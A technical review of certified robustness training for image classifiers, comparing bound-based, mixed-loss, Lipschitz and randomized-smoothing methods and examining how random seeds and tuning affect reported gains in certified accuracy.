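CROWN-IBP, introduced in 2020, uses boxes for the hidden layers but a tighter linear bound for the output. In the toy network, b lies between −0.4 and 0.2 before the ReLU. Over that range, the ReLU's output never exceeds the straight line (b + 0.4)/3, which joins its values at the two ends. Putting this line into the lead gives

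a − 3 · (b + 0.4)/3 = a − b − 0.4 = x₁ + x₂ − 0.4

The smallest value of this expression is 0.2, so the linear bound certifies an input that the box could not. It does better because x₁ and x₂ partly cancel before the minimum is taken. CROWN-IBP trains on a mixture of the two bounds:

(1 − β) · (IBP bound) + β · (linear bound)

β falls from 1 to 0 during training, so a method designed around a tighter bound finishes with plain IBP.

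In 2021, Shi and colleagues dropped both the κ and β transitions and controlled the width of the boxes directly. A linear layer multiplies a box's half-width by the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit, and a ReLU halves it on average in a new network. If the absolute weights sum to about 2, the boxes keep roughly the same width from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues chose initial weights accordingly and added a regularizer that restrains the boxes during the ramp-up. These changes led to a much shorter ramp-up and better networks, but they also added batch normalization, so the improvement can't be attributed to the initialization alone.

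### Why a looser bound can train a better network

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) report in *Certified Training* that plain IBP has consistently beaten training methods with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst-case loss. They attribute this to optimization, because tighter bounds lead to losses that gradient descent handles badly.

Linear bounds show how this can happen. CROWN usually sets the lower limit on a ReLU's output with either the line 0 or the line b, where b is the ReLU's input, depending on which fits more closely. If b ranges from −0.21 to 0.20, CROWN uses 0, and the lower limit is 0. If a tiny weight change moves the range to between −0.19 and 0.20, it uses b, and the lower limit jumps to −0.19. The ends of an IBP box move continuously with the weights, so the IBP loss has no such jumps.

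IBP's looseness also depends on the network, and training can reduce it. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures tightness on a scale where 1 means that IBP's box is the smallest box that contains all the true outputs. As the training radius grew, the tightness of IBP-trained networks on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.98. Training can lower the IBP loss by improving classification, but also by finding weights that make IBP's boxes nearly exact.

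Those weights severely restrict the network and reduce its clean accuracy. The same paper reports that a network trained with SABR, which needs much less tightness than full IBP training, reached 75.6% clean accuracy and 57.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255, with a tightness of only 0.182. This is some evidence that IBP training makes networks easier to bound than a good verifier requires.

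### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

SABR, from Müller and colleagues, propagates a small box around an adversarial example instead of a box covering every permitted change.

1. Run PGD within the full radius ε to find a damaging change.
2. Choose a smaller radius τε, where τ is between 0 and 1.
3. Move the attack point inward if necessary, so that a box of radius τε around it stays within the allowed range.
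4. Pass this box through the network and compute the IBP loss from its outputs.

At τ = 1, this is ordinary IBP training, and as τ approaches 0, it becomes adversarial training. For the toy network, suppose PGD finds the corner (x₁, x₂) = (0.6, 0.2). With τ = 0.1, the small box has radius 0.01 and its centre moves to (0.59, 0.21). IBP then gives a smallest lead of 0.34, close to the true minimum of 0.4.

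Shrinking the box reduces the overestimate more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers make boxes 10 to 100 times wider, and that this factor doesn't depend on the box's size. The effect of a ReLU does depend on size. When most of its inputs are negative, as is typical after training, a small box often lies entirely below zero and is reduced to a single point, while a larger one crosses zero and keeps the part above it. The average output width therefore grows faster than the input width.

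MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, keeps the full box and simply averages two losses:

(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (IBP loss)

α stays at a chosen value after the ramp-up, whereas κ's main job was to make the start of training stable. The table shows what each method would count as the loss on the toy input.

| Loss | Smallest lead considered | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.40 |
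| Under attack | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| SABR, τ = 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | mixture of 0.40 and −0.20 | 0.54 |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| SABR, τ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| IBP | −0.20 | 0.80 |

SABR and MTL-IBP give almost the same value here, though they calculate it quite differently. De Palma and colleagues suspected that the calculation hardly matters as long as the loss is "expressive", meaning that one parameter can move it all the way from adversarial to certified. They tried three simple ways of mixing the adversarial and certified losses, and all three matched or beat the best earlier results, with large improvements on TinyImageNet and a reduced version of ImageNet. They also found that a mixture closer to the true worst-case loss did not necessarily train a better network, which counts against SABR's original rationale.

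### Gains at small radii and at large ones

Melis and colleagues compare these losses on one seven-layer network design. Most of the results they use come from a shared code library whose developers had re-tuned the older methods. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. CC-DIST and AD-CERT also learn from an adversarially trained network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
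|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

The evidence strongly supports the methods view at small radii. From IBP to AD-CERT, certified accuracy rises by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on TinyImageNet, and clean accuracy rises even more. At 8/255, all the newer losses together added about half a point of certified accuracy, and their main benefit is a gain of about 5 points in clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that the advances shrink further when every method gets equal tuning.

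A likely reason is that the mixed losses rely more on the verifier. At 2/255, AD-CERT gives IBP a weight of only 0.01, and branch and bound can often prove robustness when IBP's bounds are too loose to do so. At 8/255, the weight is 0.5, presumably because the region to search is too large for the verifier to make up for a network that is hard to bound.

Part of the gain at small radii comes from better verifiers. Early IBP networks could be certified with a bound that takes little compute, while SABR and its successors depend on branch and bound. For AD-CERT at 2/255, training took about 7 hours and certification took about 73 hours.

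Other settings changed along with the losses. SABR also multiplies the box bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, and MTL-IBP can run its attack over a larger radius than the one tested. Both adjustments shift the balance towards adversarial training, as lowering τ or α does, so neither parameter fully describes the trade-off.

### AD-CERT and the choice of teacher

AD-CERT replaces the attack half of MTL-IBP with distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher here is an adversarially trained network of the same design, and its weights stay fixed. For each image, AD-CERT attacks the student to produce an altered image x′, then asks the student to give x′ the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered image x:

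(1 − α) · KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x′) ) + α · (IBP loss)

The teacher has no part in the IBP term, which uses the true label.

The teacher provides the student with a moderate target. If the teacher assigns 70% to frog and 10% to cat, the distillation term is lowest when the student's score for frog exceeds its score for cat by log 7, or about 1.95. With an ordinary label, the loss under attack keeps falling however large that lead becomes. Melis and colleagues suggest that finite targets make the loss smoother. Finite targets may also remove a conflict with the IBP term, since training for ever larger leads encourages large weights, which widen the boxes.

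AD-CERT reaches 35.84% certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255, 0.32 points above CC-DIST, the next best method in the table. Changing the teacher changes the result by twice that much. PGD and EDAC in the table below are two forms of adversarial training.

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's clean accuracy | Student's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 240 epochs | 35.93% | 53.17% | 35.21% |
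| PGD, 30 epochs | 42.55% | 53.90% | 35.61% |
| EDAC, 240 epochs | 42.48% | 53.49% | 35.60% |
| EDAC, 30 epochs | 41.99% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as fairly insensitive to its teacher, and its range of 0.63 points is small compared with the differences between the teachers. But AD-CERT falls slightly below plain IBP with the weakest teacher. The researchers adopted the last teacher because it did best in this comparison, which probably makes the headline figure slightly too high. AD-CERT still had a higher average than MTL-IBP and CC-DIST over three seeds.

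The student's gain also probably doesn't come mainly from inheriting the teacher's robustness. With a teacher that had only ordinary training, certified accuracy was still 35.37%. A related loss that uses no teacher, and mixes the attacked and certified leads before computing the cross-entropy, reached 34.80%. So about half of the gain over that loss came from having any teacher at all, and the rest from making the teacher robust.

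The largest advantage Melis and colleagues report for AD-CERT is 5.40 points over CC-DIST, at a radius of 2/255. Both methods used the same teacher and the settings that Melis and colleagues had chosen for AD-CERT. CC-DIST scored 59.80% in this test, but its published result is 64.60%, so most of the gap seems to come from settings or a teacher that didn't suit CC-DIST. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

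Changing the architecture made far more difference at 8/255 than any of these losses did. SortNet, an ℓ∞ Lipschitz network from 2022, has 40.39% certified accuracy at that radius, 4.55 points above AD-CERT. At 2/255 it has only 56.94%, about 8 points below AD-CERT, so neither approach is better at both radii.

### Layers and losses for Lipschitz networks

If a Lipschitz network's layers shrink most differences between images, the top class's score leads the others by too little to certify much robustness. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing the distances between them. Methods differ in how they keep the weights orthogonal, or nearly so, during training.

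The loss then has to widen the leads. A common choice, with s as the class scores and y marking the correct class, is

t · CrossEntropy( Softmax( (s − m·y) / t ), y )

The offset m lowers the correct class's score during training, so the network has to score that class above the others by a margin. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, Prach and Lampert (2023) set m to about 0.40, twice the margin needed to certify an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and the temperature t to 0.25.

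The temperature t determines how much the loss falls when a network widens a lead that already exceeds m. With two classes and a lead of 0.60, each small increase in the lead lowers the loss by 31% of that increase when t is 0.25, but by only 2% when t is 0.05. A higher temperature therefore rewards wide leads more. Brau and colleagues note that this improves certified accuracy at large radii but causes a larger drop in clean accuracy.

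Other losses encourage large margins in different ways. GloRo adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, so the correct class outscores it only when the network can certify the input. EMMA adjusts the offset for each image according to which other classes have close scores, and logit annealing puts less weight on images where the correct class already has a large margin.

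Lipschitz networks that can represent more functions don't necessarily achieve higher certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert proved that Lipschitz networks using MaxMin, a standard activation function that sorts pairs of values, can't represent a simple zigzag function of one variable. They designed an activation function that lets networks represent it, but they describe its certified accuracy only as competitive with MaxMin's.

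### Splitting the gains into layers, size and data

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 from 70.0% to 78.1% and lists the contribution of each step. The starting point was LiResNet, a convolutional network trained with generated images.

| Step | Certified accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 70.0% | – |
| Add eight large fully connected layers | 73.4% | +3.4 |
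| Orthogonalize the layers that join them to the convolutions | 74.5% | +1.1 |
| Orthogonalize the eight new layers too | 75.6% | +1.1 |
| Use better generated images, and more of them per batch | 78.1% | +2.5 |

The largest gain comes from making the network bigger, and the new method of orthogonalizing weights accounts for about 2 of the 8 points. A separate test in the paper varied only the type of fully connected layer in the final recipe. Certified accuracy ranged from 75.4% to 78.1%, and an older orthogonal layer tied with the new one but took about 60% longer to train.

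The 2.5 points for data understate the effect of generated images, because LiResNet already used them. In the paper, the final network reached 69.2% certified accuracy when trained on real images alone, so generated images add about 9 points for this network. Each ingredient's contribution depends on what is already there, which a list of steps can't show.

*LipNeXt* addresses the cost of orthogonal layers. Most earlier designs recompute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every step. LipNeXt starts with an orthogonal matrix X and multiplies it by a small rotation:

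X ← X · exp(A), with exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2

A is computed from the gradient and adjusted so that exp(A) is exactly a rotation. Because each step is small, the first few terms of the series for exp(A) are usually enough, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error. Without that correction, certified accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

LipNeXt also replaces convolutions. The LipNeXt paper proves that a convolution acting on one channel preserves all lengths only if it shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy was 53.6%.

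The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, the best earlier design, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% |
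| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

At about the same size and without generated images, the new design gains 0.6 points. That comparison also changes the loss from logit annealing to EMMA, and none of the scores includes a measure of spread across seeds. Quadrupling the parameters adds 2.0 points, generated images add 6.0, and then doubling the parameters adds 2.5. The new design therefore explains only a small part of the 11-point rise from the first row to the last. The benefit of size also depends on the radius. At 108/255 without generated images, the 256-million-parameter network had 43.3% certified accuracy and the smaller one had 45.9%.

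The best reply is that the new design made larger networks practical to train. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per epoch, while BRONet takes 10.5 minutes with 86 million. Without generated images, BRONet reaches 37.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, compared with 40.3% for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 41.2% for one with two billion parameters. The gain came directly from size, but training networks that large with earlier methods would have taken far more compute. But BRONet reaches 40.7% with generated images, so extra data can improve a small network about as much as using twelve times the parameters.

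Some certificates need extra caution. GloRo needs an estimate of each layer's Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues point out that the usual way of computing it approaches the true value from below. Stopping the computation early therefore makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt avoids this problem, but it trains with low-precision numbers, so its guarantee depends on rounding errors staying small.

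### Noise in randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, the main setting is σ, the standard deviation of the noise. Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy of the image gets the winning class, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. The certified ℓ2 radius is

(σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. If all the other votes go to the runner-up, the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). To certify a radius of 0.5, the winning class needs 97.7% of the vote at σ = 0.25 but only 84% at σ = 0.5.

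More noise also raises the largest radius a certificate can reach. Suppose the network assigns the same class to all 10,000 noisy copies of an image. At the usual confidence of 99.9%, this proves only that p₁ is at least about 99.93%, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. With σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.8, so no image can get a certificate at a radius of 1, however good the network is.

But heavier noise hides detail that the network needs. Developers usually train the network on images with the same level of noise, which helps it classify them but doesn't restore the detail. Raising σ therefore trades some clean accuracy and some certified accuracy at small radii for certificates at large radii.

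Two additions to noisy training improve certified robustness considerably. Adversarial smoothing searches for a change to the image that raises the average loss over many noisy copies, then trains the network on the changed image. Consistency training penalizes the network when its predictions differ between noisy copies. Both increase the winning class's share of the vote, and a larger share gives a larger certified radius. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* collects CIFAR-10 results for these methods, and the table gives certified accuracy with clean accuracy in brackets.

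| Training | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 61.0% (75.0%) | 43.0% (75.0%) | 32.0% (65.0%) | 22.0% (66.0%) |
| Adversarial smoothing | 67.4% (75.6%) | 57.6% (75.6%) | 47.8% (74.8%) | 38.3% (57.4%) |
| Consistency | 68.8% (77.8%) | 58.1% (75.8%) | 48.5% (72.9%) | 37.8% (52.3%) |

At a radius of 1, adversarial and consistency training each add about 16 points over training with noise alone, which is among the largest gains from any change of certified training method. The clean accuracies show that each row combines results from different networks at different radii. These networks probably differ in their noise levels (σ), so part of the gain could come from choosing σ better. The differences between the two methods are too small to rank them. Smoothing is so slow that most researchers test it on 1,000 images or fewer, and that sample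 size alone gives a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The same collection has a second set of results for adversarial smoothing, in which certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 is 74.9% instead of 67.4%. Other training choices must account for this 7.5-point difference, which is larger than the 6.4 points that adversarial smoothing gained over noise alone at that radius.

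## The view that random seeds explain many reported gains

Many gains in certified accuracy described so far are only one or two percentage points, and each score often comes from a single trained network. If a method's score varies noticeably with the seed, a new method can appear to beat an old one just because it had a luckier seed. Le and Cao argue that this problem is serious. In their MNIST experiments, the spread across seeds was larger than the biggest gain in the 11 papers they surveyed.

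### Ten seeds on two datasets

Besides the ten MNIST networks described at the start, Le and Cao trained ten on NASA photographs of Mars to detect whether an image shows frost. All were four-layer residual networks, and again only the seed changed. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% test accuracy on MNIST or 84% on Mars frost. They then used the α,β-CROWN verifier to try to certify each network on 100 images, allowing five minutes per image.

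Clean accuracy also varied little between seeds on Mars frost, with a standard deviation of 0.198 points, compared with 0.057 on MNIST. Certified accuracy varied far more, as the table shows. The last column gives the correlation between the same networks' certified accuracy on two separate sets of test images. A correlation near 1 means that networks that did well on one set also did well on the other.

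| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Average certified accuracy | Seed standard deviation | Correlation between test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
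| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.455 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

At a radius of 0.007 on MNIST, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across seeds, about 500 times that of clean accuracy. A number picked at random between 0 and 100 has the same standard deviation, so knowing the configuration was almost no help in predicting a particular network's certified accuracy.

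The factor of 500 somewhat overstates the contrast. Every run stopped soon after passing the same accuracy threshold, so the clean accuracies are similar by design. The stopping rule may also have widened the spread in certified accuracy, because some seeds probably needed more epochs than others to reach the threshold. Part of the apparent effect of the seed could therefore be due to training length.

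### Testing the spread against published gains

For each of the 11 papers, Le and Cao recorded an improvement in certified accuracy. The largest was 9.85 points and the next largest was 8.5. They then used a chi-square test to check whether the true seed standard deviation was larger than these gains. The test statistic is

(n − 1) · s² / σ₀²

Here n is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation measured across those seeds, and σ₀ is the value to test against. If the true standard deviation were σ₀ and there were ten seeds, the statistic would average 9 and would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time.

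For MNIST, with s = 28.9 and σ₀ = 9.85, the statistic is about 77. Le and Cao give the probability of such a large value by chance as 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. For Mars frost, they used the largest standard deviation, 11.8 points. With σ₀ = 9.85, the statistic is about 12.9 and the probability is 0.171, which is not significant. Lowering σ₀ to 8.5 raises the statistic to about 17.3 and reduces the probability to 0.0456, just below the usual limit of 0.05.

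If these standard deviations applied to the surveyed methods, many of the published comparisons would mean very little. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is √2 times that of one run. With a seed standard deviation of 28.9, two runs of the same method would differ by more than 9.85 points about 80% of the time.

*Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks* (Le and Cao, 2026), by the same researchers, shows how this can affect a conclusion. Le and Cao started with unpruned networks that had the same scores as those in the table. They removed between 10% and 80% of the convolutional weights, smallest first, and retrained the networks to the same accuracy threshold. On MNIST at a radius of 0.007, average certified accuracy was 54.3% without pruning, 59.7% with 40% of the weights removed and 16.6% with 80% removed.

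The paper concludes that light pruning makes MNIST networks easier to certify and heavy pruning makes them harder. With ten networks per group, the 5.4-point gain from light pruning has a standard error of about 12.5 points, so it could easily be luck. The 37.7-point loss from heavy pruning is almost four times its standard error, so it is probably real. These standard errors treat the groups as independent. Comparing each pruned network with the one it came from might give a more precise estimate.

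### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

A network could score high on 100 images because it really is easier to certify, or because it happened to suit those images. The correlations in the last column of the table help distinguish these explanations.

On MNIST the correlations were at least 0.966, so the networks that scored well by luck kept scoring well. Someone who needs to deploy one network could therefore benefit from training ten, certifying them all and keeping the best. But comparing the best of ten seeds for a new method with a single run of an old one would be misleading. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

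On Mars frost, the correlation was as low as 0.311. Le and Cao conclude that picking the best seed after verification may not produce a network that does better on new images. They credit Jordan with a similar observation in a 2023 analysis of how accuracy varies between training runs.

The low correlations also weaken the Mars frost results as evidence that seeds matter. If the spread is the same on both test sets, the correlation estimates the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between networks rather than from the choice of test images. At a radius of 0.0006, the standard deviation is 5.9 points, but the correlation of 0.311 implies that lasting differences alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.3. The same calculation gives 3 to 5.5 points at the five smaller radii and about 10 points at the largest. On MNIST the correction is negligible.

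These correlations are very imprecise because each is based on only ten networks. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.311, for example, runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The MNIST correlations are clearly higher, but the rise and fall of the Mars frost correlations from one radius to the next could be due to chance.

### How precise the spread is

Ten seeds also leave the standard deviation itself uncertain. For the MNIST figure of 28.9 points, the usual 95% range is roughly 20 to 53. The upper end is impossible, since scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50. This suggests that the normal distribution assumed by both the range and the chi-square test fits these scores badly. The MNIST result is so far from the threshold that the poor fit hardly matters, but the probability of 0.0456 for Mars frost is too close to the threshold to rely on.

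The probability of 0.0456 is too low because it was calculated for the largest of six standard deviations. A standard correction for six comparisons would raise it to about 0.27. The test was meant to show that the standard deviations for Mars frost exceed 8.5 points, but the other five are between 4.9 and 6.3.

The pruned networks suggest that the higher value at 0.0009 isn't a fluke, though. At each of the eight levels of pruning, the spread on Mars frost was also largest at 0.0009, ranging from 8.5 to 15.1 points. The spread on MNIST at a radius of 0.007 also stayed large, at between 22.8 and 29.8 points for seven of the eight levels, and fell to 14.3 only when 80% of the weights were removed. All these networks come from the same ten starting points, so they don't replace new seeds, but the repeated pattern is unlikely to be the result of a mistake in a few verification runs.

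The source of the variation is less clear, because images on which the verifier ran out of time probably count as failures. If timeouts cause much of the spread, a longer time limit would narrow it. Separate counts of proofs, successful attacks and timeouts would show how much timeouts contribute. Lipschitz networks, which several of the surveyed papers study, avoid this problem because their certificates need no search.

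### Why ordinary training may exaggerate the effect

The most important objection is that Le and Cao's networks had only ordinary training, while the gains in their survey come from networks trained for robustness. An ordinary loss does not directly reward stability, so networks with nearly identical clean accuracy can differ greatly in how much change they withstand. Certified training does reward stability, so the seed should have less effect on certified accuracy.

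Testing at a single radius also turned modest differences in robustness between seeds into large differences in score. On MNIST, average certified accuracy fell from 81.6% to 54.3% to 22.3% as the radius rose from 0.006 to 0.007 to 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A seed that shifted the whole curve by 0.001 would therefore produce a difference close to the 28.9-point spread. That shift is one-seventh of the 0.007 radius, or about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 brightness scale.

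The Mars frost radii are smaller still. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as usual, a radius of 0.0009 is less than a quarter of one brightness level, too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The radius of 8/255 used in many CIFAR-10 experiments is about 35 times as large.

Networks trained for robustness can have a much flatter curve. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP, tested one MNIST network at several radii. Its certified accuracy was 95.7% at a radius of 0.2, 93.0% at 0.3 and 87.9% at 0.4. Between 0.3 and 0.4, it lost about 0.05 points for every 0.001 increase in radius, compared with 30 points for Le and Cao's networks. Even if the seed shifted the curve at 0.3 by one-seventh of that radius, certified accuracy would change by only 1 or 2 points.

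The same paper also contradicts Le and Cao's finding that none of the surveyed papers reported any measure of uncertainty. An appendix gives results from five runs each of ten small MNIST networks trained with CROWN-IBP, with standard deviations of certified accuracy between 0.008 and 0.9 points. But the paper gives no standard deviation for the CIFAR-10 result that Le and Cao recorded, and it warns that plain IBP training can vary a lot across models and initializations. So it isn't safe to assume that robust training varies as much as ordinary training, or that its variation is negligible.

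### Which gains could be luck

The comparison also depends on what counts as a gain. The table shows four entries from the survey and each method's lead over the best earlier result in the same paper's comparison.

| Method | Gain in the survey | Setting | Lead over the best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 9.85 points | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | 0.08 points |
| SABR | 7.26 points | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 0.16 points |
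| Lipschitz networks with generated images | 3.95 points | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 3.95 points |
| BRONet | 2.7 points | ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 72/255 | 2.7 points |

The 9.85-point gap is between CROWN-IBP and the original IBP results, which were verified with a looser bound at test time, so part of the gap comes from the verifier. A method based on linear bounds had already reached 53.89% certified accuracy, just below CROWN-IBP's 53.97%, although CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy was about 3 points higher. At a radius of 8/255, CROWN-IBP had a more convincing advantage of 3.9 points over the best IBP network that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained themselves.

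For SABR, the figure of 7.26 matches its lead over an earlier method, IBP-R. SABR scored 35.13% and IBP-R scored 27.87%, but an IBP network from 2021 had already scored 34.97%. When Müller and colleagues certified IBP and SABR networks with the same precise verifier, IBP scored slightly higher, at 35.30% against 35.25%.

Correcting the survey in this way weakens the claim that seeds could explain gains of nearly 10 points, but strengthens the more modest claim that seeds could decide which method ranks first. If each method is run only once, a gain of 9.85 points is hard to attribute to chance when the standard deviation across seeds is below about 3.5 points. For a lead of 0.16 points to be equally hard to attribute to chance, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.06 points.

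The spread often appears to be larger than that. Altstidl and colleagues warn that small adjustments, including a different seed, can raise certified accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 point. Their results for SortNet with dropout were 41.23% with 1 million generated images, 40.35% with 5 million and 41.32% with 10 million. There is no obvious reason for 5 million images to give a worse result than either 1 or 10 million, so the dip is probably noise.

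This level of noise is a problem for many comparisons between similar designs. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, compares seven types of layer on CIFAR-10 with generated images. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 78.3% for the new layer and 78.2% and 78.1% for the next two. The paper calls the new layer the best choice overall, but these are single values with no measure of seed spread, so they can't establish a ranking among the top three.

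A gain that appears across many training runs is much harder to dismiss as luck, even if nobody repeated any of them. Altstidl and colleagues trained 27 baselines on CIFAR-10 with different designs, sizes and numbers of epochs, then trained each again with three amounts of generated images. All 81 networks trained with generated images had higher certified accuracy than their baselines, and the smallest gain was 0.63 points. Luck would almost never produce such a consistent result if generated images made no difference.

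On ImageNet, BRONet beat LiResNet by 2.3 points at a radius of 36/255, both without generated images (37.6% against 35.3%) and with them (40.7% against 38.4%). Those are separate training runs, so the gain is probably not just a lucky seed. On CIFAR-10 with generated images, BRONet's lead at the same radius was only 0.2 points, which could easily be luck.

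## Whether gains in certified training survive equal tuning

A gain of several points in certified accuracy is hard to explain by luck alone, but careful tuning can account for it. Papers on certified training usually copy an older method's score from its original publication, which may have used a weaker verifier or poorly chosen settings. Two teams measured how much of the apparent progress disappears when every method gets similar tuning and verification.

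### A shared library and a grid search

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) put six certified training methods into one code library. For each dataset and radius, they used every method to train the same seven-layer network for the same number of epochs, and gave one verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. They then tuned each method with a grid search, trying listed values for settings such as the training radius, the penalty on large weights and MTL-IBP's α. They mostly kept the published values of τ, which sets the size of SABR's box.

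They also corrected how earlier code handled batch normalization. In some implementations, the attack used running averages while the clean loss used statistics from the current batch, so one weight update mixed two slightly different versions of the network.

The table shows certified accuracy for four of the methods, first as originally published and then as retuned by Mao and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
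|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% → 55.99% | 34.97% → 35.28% | 17.87% → 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% → 57.11% | 33.38% → 32.59% | 17.93% → 22.14% |
| SABR | 62.84% → 63.61% | 35.13% → 35.34% | 20.46% → 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24% → 64.41% | 35.44% → 35.41% | 26.09% → 27.73% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two older methods gained about 3 points each and the two newer ones about 1. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4, which is still far more than chance could explain. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead fell from 0.47 points to 0.13. Averaged over three seeds, IBP scored 34.99% and MTL-IBP 35.23%, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18 points, so neither is clearly better.

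At 2/255, more than half of each older method's 3-point gain seems to come from a stronger verifier rather than from better training, because the original papers used bounds that are quick to compute. Mao and colleagues' IBP network scores 54.22% when measured with IBP bounds, and their CROWN-IBP network scores 54.86% with CROWN-IBP bounds.

Settings mattered more than the new code in the one case where Mao and colleagues measured the two separately. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the published IBP score was 93.10%. The new code reached 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% after tuning.

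Their own scores are probably slightly high. They used one fixed seed for the main results, and when they trained each method with three seeds, the average was below the main score in 23 of 30 cases, by at most 0.7 points. Choosing settings that did well with one seed would likely produce this pattern.

### Why a single score can mislead

Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated any improvement in clean accuracy as a bonus. The tuning goal affects which network counts as better. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original CROWN-IBP network had 71.52% clean accuracy and 53.97% certified accuracy, while the retuned one had 67.60% and 57.11%. The retuned network is better on certified accuracy, but the original has the higher sum of the two scores, the measure De Palma and colleagues used to tune MTL-IBP. Most papers don't disclose their tuning goal.

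Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare whole Pareto fronts instead. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on at least one. A method's Pareto front consists of the networks that no other network trained with that method dominates. Neither CROWN-IBP network above dominates the other, but Kaulen and colleagues found a configuration that dominates both, with 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy.

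They searched for each method's front in five steps.

1. Train ten networks with random settings from wide ranges. Measure their clean accuracy, and use cheap bounds to estimate their certified accuracy.
2. For each of the two scores, fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which predicts how an untried configuration would score and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Train the configuration that is expected to improve the front most, then update the models and repeat until 100 networks have been trained.
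4. Run the whole search with three seeds and merge the fronts.
5. Certify the networks on the merged front with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Where several networks have nearly identical scores, certify only one.

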